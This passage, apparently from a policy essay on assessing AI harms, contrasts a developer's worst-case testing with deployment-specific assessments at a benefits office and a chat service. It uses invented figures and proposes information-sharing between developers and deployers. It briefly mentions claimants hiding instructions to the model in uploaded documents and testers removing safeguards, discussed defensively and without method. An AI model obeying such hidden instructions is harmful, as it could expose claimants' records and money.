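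A developer can't solve this by removing all prejudice from the model. Raman and colleagues give the example of old property deeds with clauses that barred people of certain races from owning or occupying a home. A model that can no longer produce racist language may be unable to help officials find those clauses. This resembles the difficulty with phishing, except that here the text looks bad although the user's purpose is good.

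Raman and colleagues conclude that nobody can set a single standard of fair outcomes for a general-purpose model. They would instead require developers and deployers to gather and share information. They argue that a threshold based on computing power would be particularly unsuitable, because even a very simple statistical model can discriminate when a bank or employer relies on it.

### One model, two deployments

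Suppose the benefits office receives 40,000 valid claims a year, 10,000 of them from people writing in a second language. The figures are invented.

| Claimants | Valid claims | Share the model wrongly advises refusing | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-language writers | 30,000 | 2% | 600 |
| Second-language writers | 10,000 | 6% | 600 |
| All | 40,000 | 3% | 1,200 |

A developer's general test might report 97 per cent accuracy, but that figure would not show that a quarter of the claimants receive half of the wrong advice. The harm also depends on the clerks. If they notice half of the mistakes, 600 people wrongly lose support. If the office gives them less time for each claim and they notice only one mistake in ten, the number rises to 1,080 with the same model. Khlaaf, whose list of roles for a person "in the loop" includes "warm body", warns that organisations often add such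 a person without saying what they should do.

The Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *AI Impact Assessment* (2024) shows what else the office would have to find out. The form requires officials to explain what problem the system would solve, what alternatives they considered, who would use the system and whom it would affect, and to identify its legal basis and possible effects on fundamental rights. The model's developer can answer almost none of these questions. The ministry requires a new assessment if the system's purpose changes, even when a system that recognises ships starts to recognise other vehicles. It also warns that a completed form doesn't prove that a system is safe.

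A claimant at the benefits office could also hide instructions to the model in an uploaded document, or a clerk could use the system to find a former partner's address. These misuses depend on the money and records that the office has connected to the model, so someone who tested only the model might find the weakness but could not estimate the harm.

The company can describe the conditions under which people use the chat service, but not what they use it for. It knows that the service handles only text, has no tools and has no user accounts. It can ask what would happen if a frightened teenager or somebody with chest pain relied on the answers. To cover criminals, it has to make assumptions about their skills, money and aims, which turns the assessment into a worst-case assessment for one form of access.

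| Possible harm | Worst-case assessment of the model | Assessment of the benefits office | Assessment of the chat service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang finds flaws in hospital software | Likely to reveal it | Would miss it | Would reveal it only if the assessor includes hostile strangers |
| Second-language claimants wrongly lose support | Would miss it | Likely to reveal it, with numbers | Outside its scope |
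| A claimant manipulates the model with a hidden instruction | May reveal the weakness but not the cost | Likely to reveal both | Outside its scope |
| A clerk looks up a private address | Would miss it | Likely to reveal it | Outside its scope |
| A user follows bad medical advice | Would miss it, since nobody intends harm | Outside its scope | Likely to reveal it |
| A gang retrains a downloaded copy | Would reveal it if the envelope includes open weights | Would miss it | Would miss it |

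No column covers every row, and the safety of one deployment is not evidence that the other is safe. The chat company would learn almost nothing about misuse by criminals from ten years without a complaint at the benefits office. A finding that the model is useless to criminals would be equally poor evidence that the benefits office's use of it won't leave a tenant without rent money.

### What developers and deployers should tell each other

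The developer knows how the model behaves in general, and the deployer knows the people and procedures around it. Raman and colleagues divide the work on fairness accordingly. They recommend that developers study how their choices affect later products and disclose which deployers use their models. They recommend that deployers disclose what they use a model for and whether they have modified it, and test it before and after people start using it. The following table applies the same division to misuse and safety more generally.

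| Subject | Developer gives the deployer | Deployer adds | Deployer reports back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The version, tools and settings that the developer tested | The use, the users, the people affected and the limits | Any new purpose, tool or retraining |
| Ability | Results on relevant tasks and known weaknesses | Error rates on its own past cases | Failures that the tests did not predict |
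| Unequal errors | Differences between languages or groups in general tests | Error rates for each group it serves | Differences that remain after corrections |
| Manipulation | How often hidden instructions succeeded in tests | What money or records an attacker could reach | Attempted and successful attacks |
| Safeguards | Which ones run on the developer's servers, and which a customer can remove | Human review, a way to appeal, and a procedure for working without the model | Safeguards that failed or blocked honest work |

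The benefits office should measure its own error rates rather than rely on the developer's figures. It could run the model on a few thousand past claims, compare the advice with decisions that experienced clerks have checked, and break down the mistakes by group. Past decisions may also be unfair, so somebody should review a sample of them afresh. The office should also watch the clerks use the system, since the number of mistakes they catch matters as much as the number the model makes.

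Some information should not go to everyone. A detailed account of how testers removed a model's safeguards could help someone misuse it, so the developer can give ordinary customers a summary and reserve the details for vetted reviewers. Raman and colleagues make a similar exception for data about users' race, sexuality or migration status. Such data may expose people to surveillance, so deployers could share it only with auditors and public agencies.

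Reports from deployers matter because a single deployer may never see a rare fault. Suppose a fault affects one decision in 20,000 and each office makes 10,000 decisions a year. Each office has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no cases in a year. A hundred such offices would see about 50 cases between them, but they would recognise the pattern only if somebody collected the reports. Knowing which organisations use the same model also matters, according to Raman and colleagues, because one person could suffer from the same bias when applying for a job, a home and a course.

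Good records also help establish who was responsible. Wang and colleagues point out that a company that retrains a model may change it so much that the company's contribution is hard to separate from the developer's. If the developer has recorded which version it tested and the company has recorded each change, an investigator can at least repeat the tests on both versions.

The developer of an open-weight model may not know who is deploying it, so it has to publish the information and provide an address for reports, though nobody is obliged to send any. The chat company can report harmful conversations and new ways of getting past the safeguards. But its users don't have accounts, so it can't easily tell the developer whether 200 suspicious requests came from one person or 200 people.
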